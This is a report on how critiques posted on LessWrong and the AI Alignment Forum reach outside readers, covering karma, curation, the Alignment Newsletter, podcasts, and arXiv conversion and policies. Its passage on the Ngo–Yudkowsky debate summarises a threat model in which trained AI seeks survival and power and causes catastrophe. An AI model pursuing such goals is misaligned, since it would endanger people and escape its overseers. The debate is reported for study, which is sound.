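# How LessWrong and Alignment Forum critiques reach readers outside the forums

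## What the forums are, how critiques leave them and how reach is counted

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are websites where people publish long posts about artificial intelligence and argue over them in the comments. Both focus heavily on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits write there, often to critique a new paper, forecast or company announcement. The papers and forecasts they critique circulate on X, in newspapers and in other research papers, among people who may never visit either site.

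In this report, a *claim* is the paper, post, forecast or announcement being criticized. A *critique* is a forum post or comment arguing that the claim is wrong, overstated or badly supported. An *outside reader* is someone who doesn't follow either forum directly. The question is how often a critique reaches as many outside readers as the claim did, and what determines whether it does.

### Two sites on one database

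LessWrong is the older site. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started it in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. According to LessWrong's FAQ, his writing there drew in people who cared about both rationality and AI, and the site has covered both subjects ever since. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs LessWrong, reported 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views for the year.

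Anyone can open an account, but a moderator reads each new user's first post or comment before it goes live. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes a public list of what the moderators reject, usually with a reason. Common reasons are beginner-level material about AI and a failure to engage with earlier discussion of the topic. A separate LessWrong policy, since updated, barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-generated text. These rules affect the targets of critiques as well as the critics, because an academic who has never used the site and wants to defend her paper there must also wait for a moderator to read her first post or comment.

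The same team opened the Alignment Forum in October 2018, after two months of public testing. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, LessWrong's lead developer, Habryka (2018), presented it as a hub for technical alignment research. It is much harder to get into than LessWrong. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post and comment without review. Everyone else can either submit a post and wait up to three days for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the post.

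LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share code, a database and user accounts. Everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member of that forum promotes it. In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator compared members to curators and added that most people with posts on the forum are not members.

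The academic who started that discussion thought that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Alignment Forum. The academic also thought that most academics on Twitter (now X) would see a post that appeared only on LessWrong as a contribution to a site about rationality. The administrator replied that researchers are comfortable linking to Alignment Forum posts because the bar is high. They may both be right. Promotion to the Alignment Forum makes a critique easier to pass on to academics, but most critics can't promote their own posts.

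### Karma and curation

Readers vote on posts and comments to produce a score called karma. Votes carry different weights, so the score doesn't equal the number of voters. On the scale in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a new member and 2 from a member with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth 1 to 16 points, with the maximum reserved for members with 500,000 karma. Leaving downvotes aside, a post can reach 125 karma with 63 ordinary votes or 21 strong votes from members with 1,000 karma each. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate tally.

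Karma determines how long a post stays in view. LessWrong's list of latest posts uses the same formula as Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, which weighs a post's karma against its age. Moderators also sort posts into "Frontpage", which every visitor sees by default, and "Personal blogposts", which appear in that list only for visitors who choose to see them. Frontpage posts are meant to be timeless and to explain more than persuade. A critique of a recent paper fits neither criterion well, so whether it reaches the Frontpage depends largely on the moderator's judgement.

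Curation brings a post more readers. The moderators pick about three Frontpage posts a week, mark them with a star and email them to a mailing list. In January 2025, LessWrong said the list had over 30,000 subscribers and that more than half of them typically opened the email. A curated critique would therefore be opened something like 15,000 times, though some of those readers surely read the forum anyway and don't count as outside readers. The moderators also avoid curating news that will not matter in a few years, which again makes critiques of passing claims less likely to be picked.

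### Five routes out

Newsletters are a long-standing way for forum posts to reach readers. LessWrong sends its own curated email, and independent newsletters such as the Alignment Newsletter summarise forum posts alongside academic papers. An editor's choice matters more than forum votes in determining what subscribers see, and many will read the summary without opening the post.

Podcasts and narrations depend on karma much more mechanically. The audio feed "LessWrong (Curated & Popular)" carries every curated post and every post with at least 125 karma, and a second feed lowers the threshold to 30. Both thresholds are above the average of 27.8 karma that Lightcone Infrastructure reported for posts in November 2025, excluding those from a writing residency it hosted that month. Audio versions also omit some of the text. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous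 critic titotal (2025), criticizes the forecasts behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its narration runs for over an hour and omits all eleven footnotes.

On X, the critic or a reader posts a link, a screenshot or a thread that retells the argument. X's view count measures how often the post appeared on a screen, so it doesn't show how many people opened the critique. Social media also spread claims second-hand. By December 2025 the AI 2027 website had more than 9 million views, and Lightcone, which built the site, guessed in a fundraising post that articles, videos and social media posts about the scenario had reached around 100 million people. If that guess is roughly right, most people who know the claim have never seen the original and would miss a correction published there.

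arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post preprints, papers made public before or without peer review. A critic can rewrite a forum post as a preprint, at a considerable cost in time, and in return gets a document that academics know how to find and cite.

A paper can cite a forum post as it stands. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites a 2022 Alignment Forum post, giving its web address and the date of access. But the reference list names "Alignment Forum" as the author, so a search for papers citing the person who wrote the post would miss this citation. Reviews limited to peer-reviewed research leave out critiques that exist only as forum posts, however good they are. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), one such review, excludes both arXiv preprints and forum discussions, and acknowledges that this omits a significant part of the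 field.

### Three kinds of reach

A critique has *direct reach* when outside readers come across the critique itself, through a link, summary, narration or citation. It has *indirect reach* when they come across its argument in another text, such as a later paper, whether or not that text credits the forum. *Correction at the source* happens when the people who made the criticized claim change their own text, code or later paper in response.

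A critique can change a paper even if it gets almost no attention outside the forum. In an invented example, a university group posts a preprint reporting that a language model catches 80% of its own mistakes. A thread about it gets two million views on X, and four newspapers cover it. Ten days later, a forum user points out that two thirds of the test questions also occur in the model's training data, and that the figure drops to 55% without them. The post earns 40 karma. No newsletter mentions it and nobody links to it on X. But one member of the group happens to read it, and the group reruns the test and uploads a second version of the preprint. In it, they report 55% and thank the forum user in one line, but don't explain what was wrong.

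Direct reach is close to zero here because hardly anyone outside the forum saw the critique. Indirect reach is also close to zero because the new version contains the right number without the argument for it. Correction at the source still succeeded, since everyone who opens the preprint from then on gets the right number, though anyone who saw only the thread still has the old one.

The acknowledgement makes this case easy to classify. Without it, an outsider could hardly tell whether the group was responding to the forum or had found the error itself, because timing alone is weak evidence that a critique caused a change.

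### The reach table

Each of the six disputes gets the same short table. Filled in for the invented case, with every count made on 1 June, it looks like this:

| | Claim | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2,000,000 views, main thread (1 June) | not found (1 June) |
| Press | 4 articles (1 June) | not found (1 June) |
| Newsletters and podcasts | 2 newsletters (1 June) | not found (1 June) |
| Discussion sites | 310 points on Hacker News (1 June) | not found (1 June) |
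| Citations | 6 (1 June) | 0 (1 June) |
| Changes to the original | second version, 80% becomes 55% (1 June) | none (1 June) |

"Not found" means that a search turned up nothing. The true count may still be above zero, because the search may have missed a small newsletter or a deleted post. The last row also has an entry for the critique, since critics sometimes revise their own posts.

This report compares figures only within a row and only in the same unit, such as views with views or citations with citations. Otherwise, someone could choose the unit after seeing the figures and make either side look larger. For 2025, Lightcone counted about 5 million unique users for the website of a single scenario, AI 2027, and 4.2 million for all of LessWrong, but LessWrong had more than twice as many page views, with 22 million against 10 million.

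Dates matter for a similar reason. The same fundraising post says that LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in previous years. But it also reprints an estimate of around 3 million users from the year before, and a rise from 3 million to 4.2 million is only 40%. Perhaps the two figures cover different periods or were counted differently, but readers can't tell without a date and method for each.

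The table gives no total score because its rows measure different things. Karma has no row because it measures approval inside the forum, weighted by the standing of the voters. Follower counts measure how many people might see a post, and the followers of two accounts overlap to an unknown degree. Views count the same person repeatedly. A citation takes a researcher some effort, but it arrives months later and may come from a paper that rejects the work it cites. Adding 125 karma and six citations to two million views would still give about two million, so a total would in effect measure only views on X.

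Critiques also come out later than the claims they address. The first few days of attention usually go to the claim alone, and people who read about it then have little reason to come back. By any given date, the critique has had less time to collect citations, so some of the gap in citation counts can be due to age. The claim may also have changed in the meantime. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and Eli Lifland, who worked on its forecasts, released an updated model on 8 June. titotal had written most of a critique before the update and published it on 19 June, granting that the new model dealt with some of the objections but maintaining that most still stood. Readers of the critique then had to work out which version each objection was about.

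These counts don't show who was right. titotal had Lifland check the draft for errors, but LessWrong doesn't require critics to do this. Karma is a poor substitute for such a check. The AI Alignment Forum likens its voting to peer review, but LessWrong tells members to upvote whatever they want to see more of, and that can include an argument that later turns out to be wrong. Equal reach is therefore a point of comparison and not always the ideal. If the claim is sound and the critique is confused, it is better that few people see the critique, or at least that they see it together with the reply. A wide gap between the two columns may mean that a needed correction never reached readers, or that people sensibly ignored a bad argument. Finding out which requires examining the substance of the dispute.

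## The Alignment Newsletter and the newsletters and podcasts that followed it

Few outside readers have the hours needed to judge a technical dispute, but a newsletter editor can do some of the work for them. Rohin Shah did this from April 2018 to July 2022 in the Alignment Newsletter, a roughly weekly email about new research on AI alignment. He started it as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

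### How Shah put an issue together

The newsletter grew out of weekly emails that Shah wrote for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. Each issue covered recent papers and forum posts, with a highlights section for the ones he most wanted researchers to know about. Each entry had a title, a summary with its writer's name, and often a separate paragraph labelled "Rohin's opinion".

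In November 2021, Shah summarized a paper about Overcooked, a cooking video game in which players have to cooperate, on the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the newsletter's audio version. The researchers trained an AI agent alongside many other agents, including copies saved partway through training, and it scored higher with human partners than an agent trained against a model of human play. In his comments on the paper, Shah said it was still unsettled whether training on a broad task beats training on the exact task of interest. He also pointed out that the new agent couldn't learn the quirks of human play, which an agent trained on human data could exploit.

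Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, wrote that opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that people write up ideas they already think are important, so even honest authors are biased in favor of their own results, and that many papers and posts are written more to impress than to convey facts. A researcher who didn't do the work can help readers judge how much it matters. Shah acknowledged the same problem with his own posts, which got no outside opinion when the newsletter covered them, and he knew of no easy fix.

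An opinion like this amounts to a short critique, which Shah's subscribers got in the same email as the claim, without the usual delay. But the doubts were Shah's, so a critique on LessWrong reached his subscribers only if he covered it or made the same argument himself.

His choice of what to cover therefore mattered a great deal. In 2019 he found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for sifting preprints. He said he could decide in about five minutes whether something belonged in the newsletter, but reading and summarising it took much longer. By 2021 his views had settled, and he was covering fewer items at greater length, chosen partly for how well they fitted his understanding of alignment. He told subscribers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He also said that when a paper had left him unenthusiastic, his opinion of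 it almost always improved after he talked to its authors. This suggests that some of his published doubts were too harsh, and the same is probably true of many forum critiques written without contacting the people they criticized.

Shah sometimes shared his planned summary of a post as a comment on the forum, where the post's author could object to it.

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours in 2019. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who also wrote summaries, spent another two to five hours between them. Shah estimated that he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year, including 300 to 400 that he wouldn't otherwise have spent reading and summarising.

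Shah crossposted each issue of the newsletter to LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded the audio version, and Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin, which Shah hoped would bring in AI researchers in China. Shah also kept a public spreadsheet of every item the newsletter had covered, along with a few other papers. He thought of the spreadsheet as the main product and the email as a log of changes to it. Someone who came across a paper months later could search the spreadsheet for its title and find his summary and opinion. A later critique of that paper would be harder to find this way, since it would normally have its own title and entry.

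### How many people opened it, and how many clicked

Shah published audience figures in April 2019 and again in early 2021. The open and click counts below are his subscriber counts multiplied by his percentages.

| | April 2019 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 445 | about 953 |
| Click rate | 10–15% | 4% |
| Clicks per issue | 89–133 | about 98 |

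The number of opens more than doubled in two years, while the number of clicks stayed roughly the same. The click count included every link in an issue. If an issue had ten links and each person who clicked chose one at random, a linked critique would have got about ten readers from the email in either year. A critique probably got more than that in the highlights section and fewer near the bottom. These figures leave out people who read the newsletter on the forums or on Twitter.

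Between 20% and 30% of the people who opened an issue in 2019 clicked on something in it, but by 2021 only about 10% did. Shah attributed part of the decline to a change in his writing. He had moved from what he called advertisements, which state a paper's results so that readers can decide whether to open it, to explanations, which are meant to make opening it unnecessary. He also covered fewer items, and expected that some long-standing subscribers had lost interest.

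When the newsletter covered a critique, about 950 people opened an email with Shah's account of the argument, and perhaps ten opened the argument itself. That still counts as direct reach, but it depended heavily on whether Shah had understood the critique. He couldn't count on readers to catch mistakes, because apart from one colleague at CHAI, people commented on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks.

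It's hard to say how many of these people were outside readers. Shah guessed that the AI safety field could account for only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers in 2019, even if most of its technical and policy researchers had signed up. To find out who the rest were, he picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up:

| Subscribers in Shah's sample | Number |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
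| Members of the existential risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
| People involved with AI startups | 2 |
| People he couldn't easily find | 5 |

The six researchers with no obvious interest in existential risk are the most likely to be readers from outside the forums. They make up 24% of the sample, but the sample has only 25 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 45%, or roughly 80 to 400 subscribers. Even 80 such readers would be a useful audience for a forum critique, because they can assess a technical argument and may have little other reason to visit LessWrong. Shah was surprised that they found the newsletter useful, since he wrote it for safety researchers and left much of the jargon unexplained.

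Many subscribers came through recommendations. In July 2018 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted about his favourite newsletters, and the list grew from 412 to 524 within a week. If all 112 new subscribers stayed, they made up an eighth of the list the following April. A week after the tweet, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex and LessWrong's decision to curate an issue brought in far fewer, 29 between them.

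### Shah's worry about information cascades

Shah also considered whether the newsletter might do harm, and the risk he took most seriously was an information cascade. Nearly everyone in AI safety read the newsletter, so they might all pick up the same belief from it and then become too confident in that belief because their colleagues shared it. For example, if Shah wrote that an experiment was badly designed, a researcher could hear this from five colleagues and count it as five independent judgements, even though all five had read the same paragraph.

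He wasn't very worried. Each issue contained so much that some readers would forget any given idea, so he doubted that a single idea could spread widely through it. He thought only big ideas that he repeated often could cause trouble. His main example was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had argued against that picture repeatedly, but it was still common among researchers. He also thought that established researchers wouldn't adopt a new outlook just because others had.

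The example is weak evidence, because nobody knows how common that picture would have been without the newsletter. If Shah was right to expect readers to forget single ideas, they would also forget that a particular paper contains a serious error, unless the critique came up repeatedly. Most critiques of individual papers get one mention at best.

When a reader suggested that the newsletter might strongly amplify ideas, Shah agreed that it did among AI safety researchers, but thought it had much less effect on everyone else. If Shah was right, the newsletter mostly carried critiques to people already close to the forums.

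### Two critiques in the archive

Issue #171, from January 2022, covered a debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky claimed that AI developers will keep going until they build AGI, an AI with general abilities at or beyond the human level. At that point, he argued, either the world ends or someone uses the AI to stop others from ending it. Both outcomes require an AI that can make plans with enormous consequences. In his view, training selects for that ability without controlling which goals the plans serve, and an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek survival and power. He therefore expected catastrophe by default and thought none of the proposed remedies would prevent it.

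Shah listed five objections from Ngo. One was that people could use weaker AI systems to do alignment research, which might not require dangerous long-term planning. Another was that an AI could describe a plan without carrying it out. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky replied that an AI good enough to make a real difference to alignment research would almost certainly be dangerous already, and that a plan nobody understands can cause extinction even if humans carry it out. Ngo was also more hopeful that people would agree not to use risky systems, which Shah noted the debate had hardly discussed.

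The newsletter item on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky included the claim, the critique and the reply. Shah also linked to other people's summaries, which had different emphases. This was about as fair a treatment as a critic could hope for, partly because the two had argued in a single dialogue, so summarising only one side would have been odd.

The newsletter's treatment of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is closer to an ordinary dispute. In his planned summary of OpenAI's paper, Shah reported that the model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, and a record score at predicting text. He added that OpenAI had measured this score on only one dataset because it had accidentally included the other test sets in the training data. He made GPT-3 the headline of issue #102, which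 presented the paper as being about "meta learning", the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples.

Within days of GPT-3's release, nostalgebraist (2020) wrote in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that the model was just a bigger version of its predecessor, GPT-2. The critique began as two Tumblr posts and later appeared on LessWrong. But the next headline to cast doubt on what GPT-3-style models could learn from a few examples came fifty issues after #102, or roughly a year later at a weekly pace. In Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152*, Shah led with an academic paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, under a headline that "we" had overestimated these abilities, and linked back to #102.

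This doesn't prove that Shah preferred academic critiques to forum ones, since nostalgebraist and Perez's group made different arguments and Shah may have found the later one stronger. But someone who read only the headlines would have learned about the claim in 2020 and about the doubts a year later, from a paper.

A critic on LessWrong would want the newsletter to carry a forum post rebutting a published paper, and neither case is quite that. Shah began giving issues descriptive headlines with #54, and no headline from then on mentions such a rebuttal. But each headline names only an item or two from its issue, so forum rebuttals may well have appeared lower down, where fewer people would have seen them.

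### How the newsletter ended

Shah tried to make the newsletter less dependent on himself. In September 2019, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* announced a team of eight active summarizers, pay for anyone who wanted it, and a separate publisher, Georg Arndt. This worked for a while, and the newsletter returned to a weekly schedule after appearing every two weeks over the summer. But by early 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was again producing most of the content. When a reader suggested in 2019 that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, Shah replied that the newsletter would then double in length and people wouldn't read most of it.

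No issue came out for more than five months after #171 in January 2022. In Alignment Newsletter #172, whose audio version is dated 5 July, Shah apologised for the gap. He said he had been busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter, and that he meant to continue but wouldn't promise a weekly schedule. The audio version of #173 followed on 21 July.

Issue #173 was still the last in the *Alignment Newsletter* archive on 27 July 2026, four years after it came out. Shah kept posting on LessWrong, where his list of posts from July 2023 to November 2025 includes 20 entries, mostly research from Google DeepMind, but no newsletter. The newsletter still had readers shortly before #173. Its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists more than 2,600 subscribers as of May 2022, during the gap before that issue.

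LessWrong users seem to have been glad to see the newsletter back that July. The apology issue consisted largely of job adverts and notices, but in November 2025 it had 54 karma on the LessWrong page for Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), where only three issues had more.

### What carries critiques in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Newsletter combined papers, forum posts and signed opinions, and no publication as central to the field now does the same. Critics who want to reach outside readers have to consider several newsletters and podcasts, which differ a lot in what they cover.

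Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, which he crossposts to LessWrong, is probably the most promising outlet for a forum critic. He publishes numbered round-ups of AI news and long posts on single subjects, such as a new Claude model or New York's RAISE Act, a bill regulating AI developers. He reads LessWrong, gives his own view of almost everything he quotes, and sometimes spends a whole article on one dispute, as he did with titotal's critique of AI 2027. His posts also do well on LessWrong, whose *Newsletters* page, edited by Multicore and Shah, displayed nine of them in autumn 2025, with 82 to 149 karma each. But a critique that gets two paragraphs in a very long round-up has the problem Shah described, that readers forget any one item among so many.

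Import AI, by Jack Clark, reaches further into the AI industry. It summarises research papers and adds commentary, and Shah thought in 2019 that its strong opinions had helped it succeed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which publishes some of the papers that forum critics criticise, so he has a stake in some disputes. Shah had a similar conflict of interest on a smaller scale. His final issue led with language models from DeepMind, his employer, and he regularly included a notice that the newsletter gave only his personal views. In 2019, one reader argued for an independent publisher so that subscribers would worry less about spin from DeepMind or anyone else.

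The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has published its *AI Safety Newsletter* every year from 2023 to 2026. Its leader, Hendrycks, had written summaries for Shah. The newsletter explains developments in AI to people without a technical background, so most critiques are difficult to include. An argument about how some researchers scored a test, for example, would have to become news first. The same is true of Transformer, Shakeel Hashim's newsletter, which reports on AI politics and the AI industry. Either could bring a critique to people who have never heard of LessWrong, but probably only when the claim was already famous.

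AI Safety at the Frontier, by Johannes Gasteiger, is more technical and selects noteworthy research papers, so a critique has a better chance of appearing there if the critic has turned the forum post into a preprint. On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan interviews researchers at length about their own work. If he has read a critique of a guest's paper, he can raise it with the guest, and listeners hear both the critique and the response. This counts as indirect reach unless he names the critic.

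All of these newsletters and podcasts depend on one person or a small team. The Alignment Newsletter has stopped. A regular series of summaries of LessWrong and EA Forum posts also went on hiatus, and its author directed readers to the forums' own digests and to automatic narrations.

Automatic narrations don't depend on an editor's energy or taste. LessWrong has two such feeds, with thresholds of 125 and 30 karma. The Nonlinear Library similarly used text-to-speech software to narrate posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum that passed a karma threshold.

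Few issues of Shah's own newsletter would have qualified under these rules, although nearly everyone in the field read it. By November 2025, only 24 of its 173 issues had reached 30 karma, and none had reached 125. Issue #13 would still have qualified for the more selective feed because moderators had curated it. The comparison is a bit unfair to the older issues, since scores have tended to rise as LessWrong has grown. Two of the nine posts by Mowshowitz passed 125.

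The feeds carry only posts, so they also leave out critiques made in comments. Critics often respond to a paper in a comment under the post that announces it, and even a comment that finds a fatal error and gets 200 karma won't become an episode. To have it narrated, the critic has to write it up as a separate post, which then has to earn enough karma itself.

When a critique does qualify for narration, listeners hear the author's own argument, which is far more than the editor's paragraph Shah's subscribers would have read. The Nonlinear Library narrated Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, which discusses complaints about DeepMind's AlphaStar, the first AI to beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II, in December 2018. DeepMind had claimed that AlphaStar acted at speeds similar to a human's, and many observers disagreed. Korzekwa first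 published the article on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, then crossposted it to LessWrong, which made it eligible for narration. But the feed had no equivalent of "Rohin's opinion", so listeners didn't hear from anyone who had checked whether the argument held up.

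## Putting forum posts on arXiv and citing them in papers

Newsletters and narrations reach most of their audience soon after a critique comes out. A researcher who finds the criticized paper two years later is more likely to look it up in Google Scholar and check which later papers cite it. A critique that exists only as a forum post may not show up there. Forum users have tried to fix this by moving posts to arXiv and by making posts easier to cite where they are.

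One researcher made the case for arXiv in an Alignment Forum post. Papers on arXiv appear in Google Scholar searches and gain extra readers from newsletters and sorting tools that follow new preprints. They also accumulate citations, which Google Scholar displays. People are more willing to read a paper that others have cited, and some then cite it too. An arXiv version also makes it harder for someone else to claim the idea, and gives academics and Wikipedia editors a more respectable source to cite.

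The same researcher thought that most LessWrong posts should stay off arXiv and recommended it for finished research that would interest people beyond LessWrong. The advice didn't address critiques specifically, but there is another reason to put them on arXiv. When a preprint cites the paper it criticizes, Google Scholar can list it among that paper's citations, so people who look up the paper can find the critique without already knowing about it.

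### What the conversion costs

The researcher said that preparing a post for arXiv could sometimes be as easy as making a PDF, and that the whole submission could take less than an hour. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv reported that submitting one usually took him under 15 minutes. But he was submitting papers he had already written as papers. Forum users who had tried to convert posts reported much more work:

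| Forum work | Extra effort for the arXiv version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Post on Goodhart's law | about 100 hours, shared by several people | accepted; 7 citations in the first year and 50 more since |
| Post on the case for agent foundations | 89 logged hours, plus an estimated 20 to 60 | accepted; no citations yet |
| Series modelling the risks of advanced AI | a few dozen hours and a couple of thousand dollars for editing | accepted; no citations yet |
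| Neel Nanda's post on grokking | about $200 for conversion to LaTeX | refused twice |
| Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI | paid help with the conversion | refused; now on another archive, OSF |

The citation figures are from the time of the comments. LaTeX is the typesetting system that most computer scientists use for papers.

The 89-hour figure is the best one here because someone recorded the hours at the time. They were spent turning a post into a paper about agent foundations, which is theoretical research on how an ideal reasoner would behave. Issa Rice, who wrote the original post, guessed that writing it had taken less than 20 hours, so the conversion took more than four times as long. His co-author David Manheim added 20 to 60 hours and put the total at close to 150, using the top of that range. Some of that time improved the paper, because the two wrote new material and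 added figures and citations. Manheim thought that adopting a more scholarly style and struggling with LaTeX margins had added nothing of substance.

The paper on Goodhart's law is the clearest success. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, and Scott Garrabrant's forum post distinguished several ways in which this happens. Manheim disagreed with parts of the post, and he and Garrabrant wrote a joint paper that extended the argument to cover his objections. Its readers can learn from those objections without having to follow a debate between the two.

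Dan Hendrycks, who had written summaries for Shah's newsletter, supported putting the forum's best work on arXiv, but thought that, as a rule of thumb, a post that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go there. Few people would spend seven and a half weeks of full-time work on a critique of one new paper, and most readers would have lost interest by the time they finished. Manheim's examples suggest that the threshold is too high, since the Goodhart post took significantly less than 300 hours of specific work and people still read the paper.

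Nanda's experience shows that good content may not be enough to get a post onto arXiv. His post was about grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. He printed the post to a PDF and submitted it, and arXiv refused it as a "blog post". Hendrycks blamed the formatting, reporting that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had thought well of the content. But moderators also refused a properly typeset version, and Nanda gave up for the time being.

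Formatting can't fully explain why arXiv refuses some submissions. It accepted the report on the risks of advanced AI, which didn't use LaTeX and had screenshots for diagrams, and another forum user pointed to roughly formatted alignment papers that moderators had let through. Byrnes wasn't told why his series was refused. He suspected its single-column layout, its casual tone with funny pictures, or its unusual mix of subjects. A critic deciding whether to take two weeks to convert a post therefore can't be sure that arXiv will accept the result.

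### From a post to a search result

A critic who is new to arXiv first needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author, who vouches that the newcomer belongs to the scientific community. Endorsers must have published enough recent papers in the field. They have to check that the critique suits the subject and that its author knows the basics, but not that the critique is correct. arXiv tells them to endorse only people who are submitting their own work. This complicates a suggestion from several forum users that one person could submit the best posts on everyone else's behalf.

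For a long time, arXiv automatically endorsed most people from known universities. Since 21 January 2026, it has required first-time authors to get an endorsement from someone in their own field (Jones, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the aim was mostly to discourage unskilled newcomers from submitting rubbish, much of it written by AI. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, mathematicians may still be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

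The change probably makes little difference to independent critics, who usually needed an endorser anyway. It mainly affects people at universities who have never posted on arXiv. Forum critics have an advantage in finding an endorser, because many alignment researchers who read the forums also publish on arXiv, and one offered in the comments to endorse people or help them find someone who would.

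Next, a moderator decides whether to accept the paper. Moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subject. They look for original and substantive research in a scholarly format and a reasonably neutral tone, but they don't review papers as a journal would or give feedback. Forum critiques are often blunt, and a title like nostalgebraist's *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* might count against a submission. An author can appeal a refusal, and the decision on the appeal is final.

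A paper gets a permanent identifier once arXiv announces it, and it goes out in the mailing for its category. Hendrycks warned forum users to choose the category carefully. He wrote that technical work on neural networks belongs in machine learning, computer vision or language, and that authors shouldn't put it only under artificial intelligence. He recommended "Computers and Society" for conceptual pieces.

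Google's crawler then visits the paper's web page, and Google Scholar tries to extract the title, authors and date. The page can supply these in metadata tags, such as "citation_title", which are short pieces of code that readers don't see. Reference managers, the programs researchers use to store their sources, can use the same kind of data to fill in citations automatically. Google Scholar also links each paper it indexes to the papers in its reference list.

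arXiv supplies this data for its papers, so authors don't have to think about it. It also keeps papers permanently and removes them on request only if the author had no legal right to submit them. Manheim regretted posting an earlier paper, which he called poorly researched and which other people's work had already superseded. A critic who makes a mistake can upload a corrected version, but can't quietly delete the paper.

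### Which critiques the new rules keep out

In late 2025, arXiv tightened its treatment of computer science reviews, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. Submitters now have to show that a journal or conference has accepted the paper after peer review. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and blamed language models for making them easy to produce. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. It had rarely accepted reviews before, and mainly when they came from known researchers.

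The first version of 404 Media's story gave the impression that arXiv had stopped accepting all computer science papers still under peer review. The outlet corrected the story to make clear that the rule covers only review articles and position papers.

The rule shuts out a common kind of forum critique, the general argument that a research programme is misguided or a forecast rests on weak assumptions. If the critic reports no new results, a moderator could easily class the critique as a position paper. Some machine learning conferences review position papers, but the review takes months. A survey of objections to a method has the same problem. Hendrycks's advice to put conceptual work under "Computers and Society" is also less useful now, because that category is part of computer science.

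Critics who run a new experiment or reanalyse the data can still submit an ordinary research article. For example, doubts raised on a forum about a method for finding latent knowledge in language models became a DeepMind paper.

arXiv's "comments-on" format seems to suit shorter critiques. *Policies for specific content types* describes these as papers that discuss another paper and don't have to stand on their own. A comment has to give the original paper's arXiv number in its record, and the original authors may post a reply under the same conditions. The comment on Apple's paper about reasoning models began partly as a joke and took this form in 2025.

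Each critic may post only one comment on a given paper and must add any further objections as new versions of it. The original authors must likewise update their first reply. This keeps a long argument in two documents, which are easier for an outside reader to follow than a forum thread with 80 comments. But the policy requires only that the comment point to the original paper, not that the original point back, so people who open the original could still miss the critique.

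Comments also have to meet arXiv's usual standards, and moderators typically refuse opinion pieces and very short work. A critic who has found one decisive error may need only two paragraphs to explain it, which is fine on LessWrong but may be too short for arXiv. With rare exceptions, the original must also be on arXiv, which mostly rules out comments on company blog announcements and on forecasts with their own websites, such as AI 2027. Critics of these have to write a full research article, get a position paper through peer review or use another archive. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, gives Stanford authors an immediate DOI, a permanent identifier for citations, for papers that arXiv's rule excludes. Most forum critics aren't at Stanford, but they can use OSF, as Byrnes did.

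Language models could make conversion less work, since a critic could ask one to rewrite a post in academic style and add references. This became riskier in May 2026, when Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced penalties for authors who plainly hadn't checked text from a language model. 404 Media reported that they would face a one-year ban. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references and leftover instructions from the model as examples of evidence arXiv would act on. Critics can still use a model for the rewriting, but they have to check every reference themselves, which takes up some of the time they hoped to save.

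### Citing a post where it is

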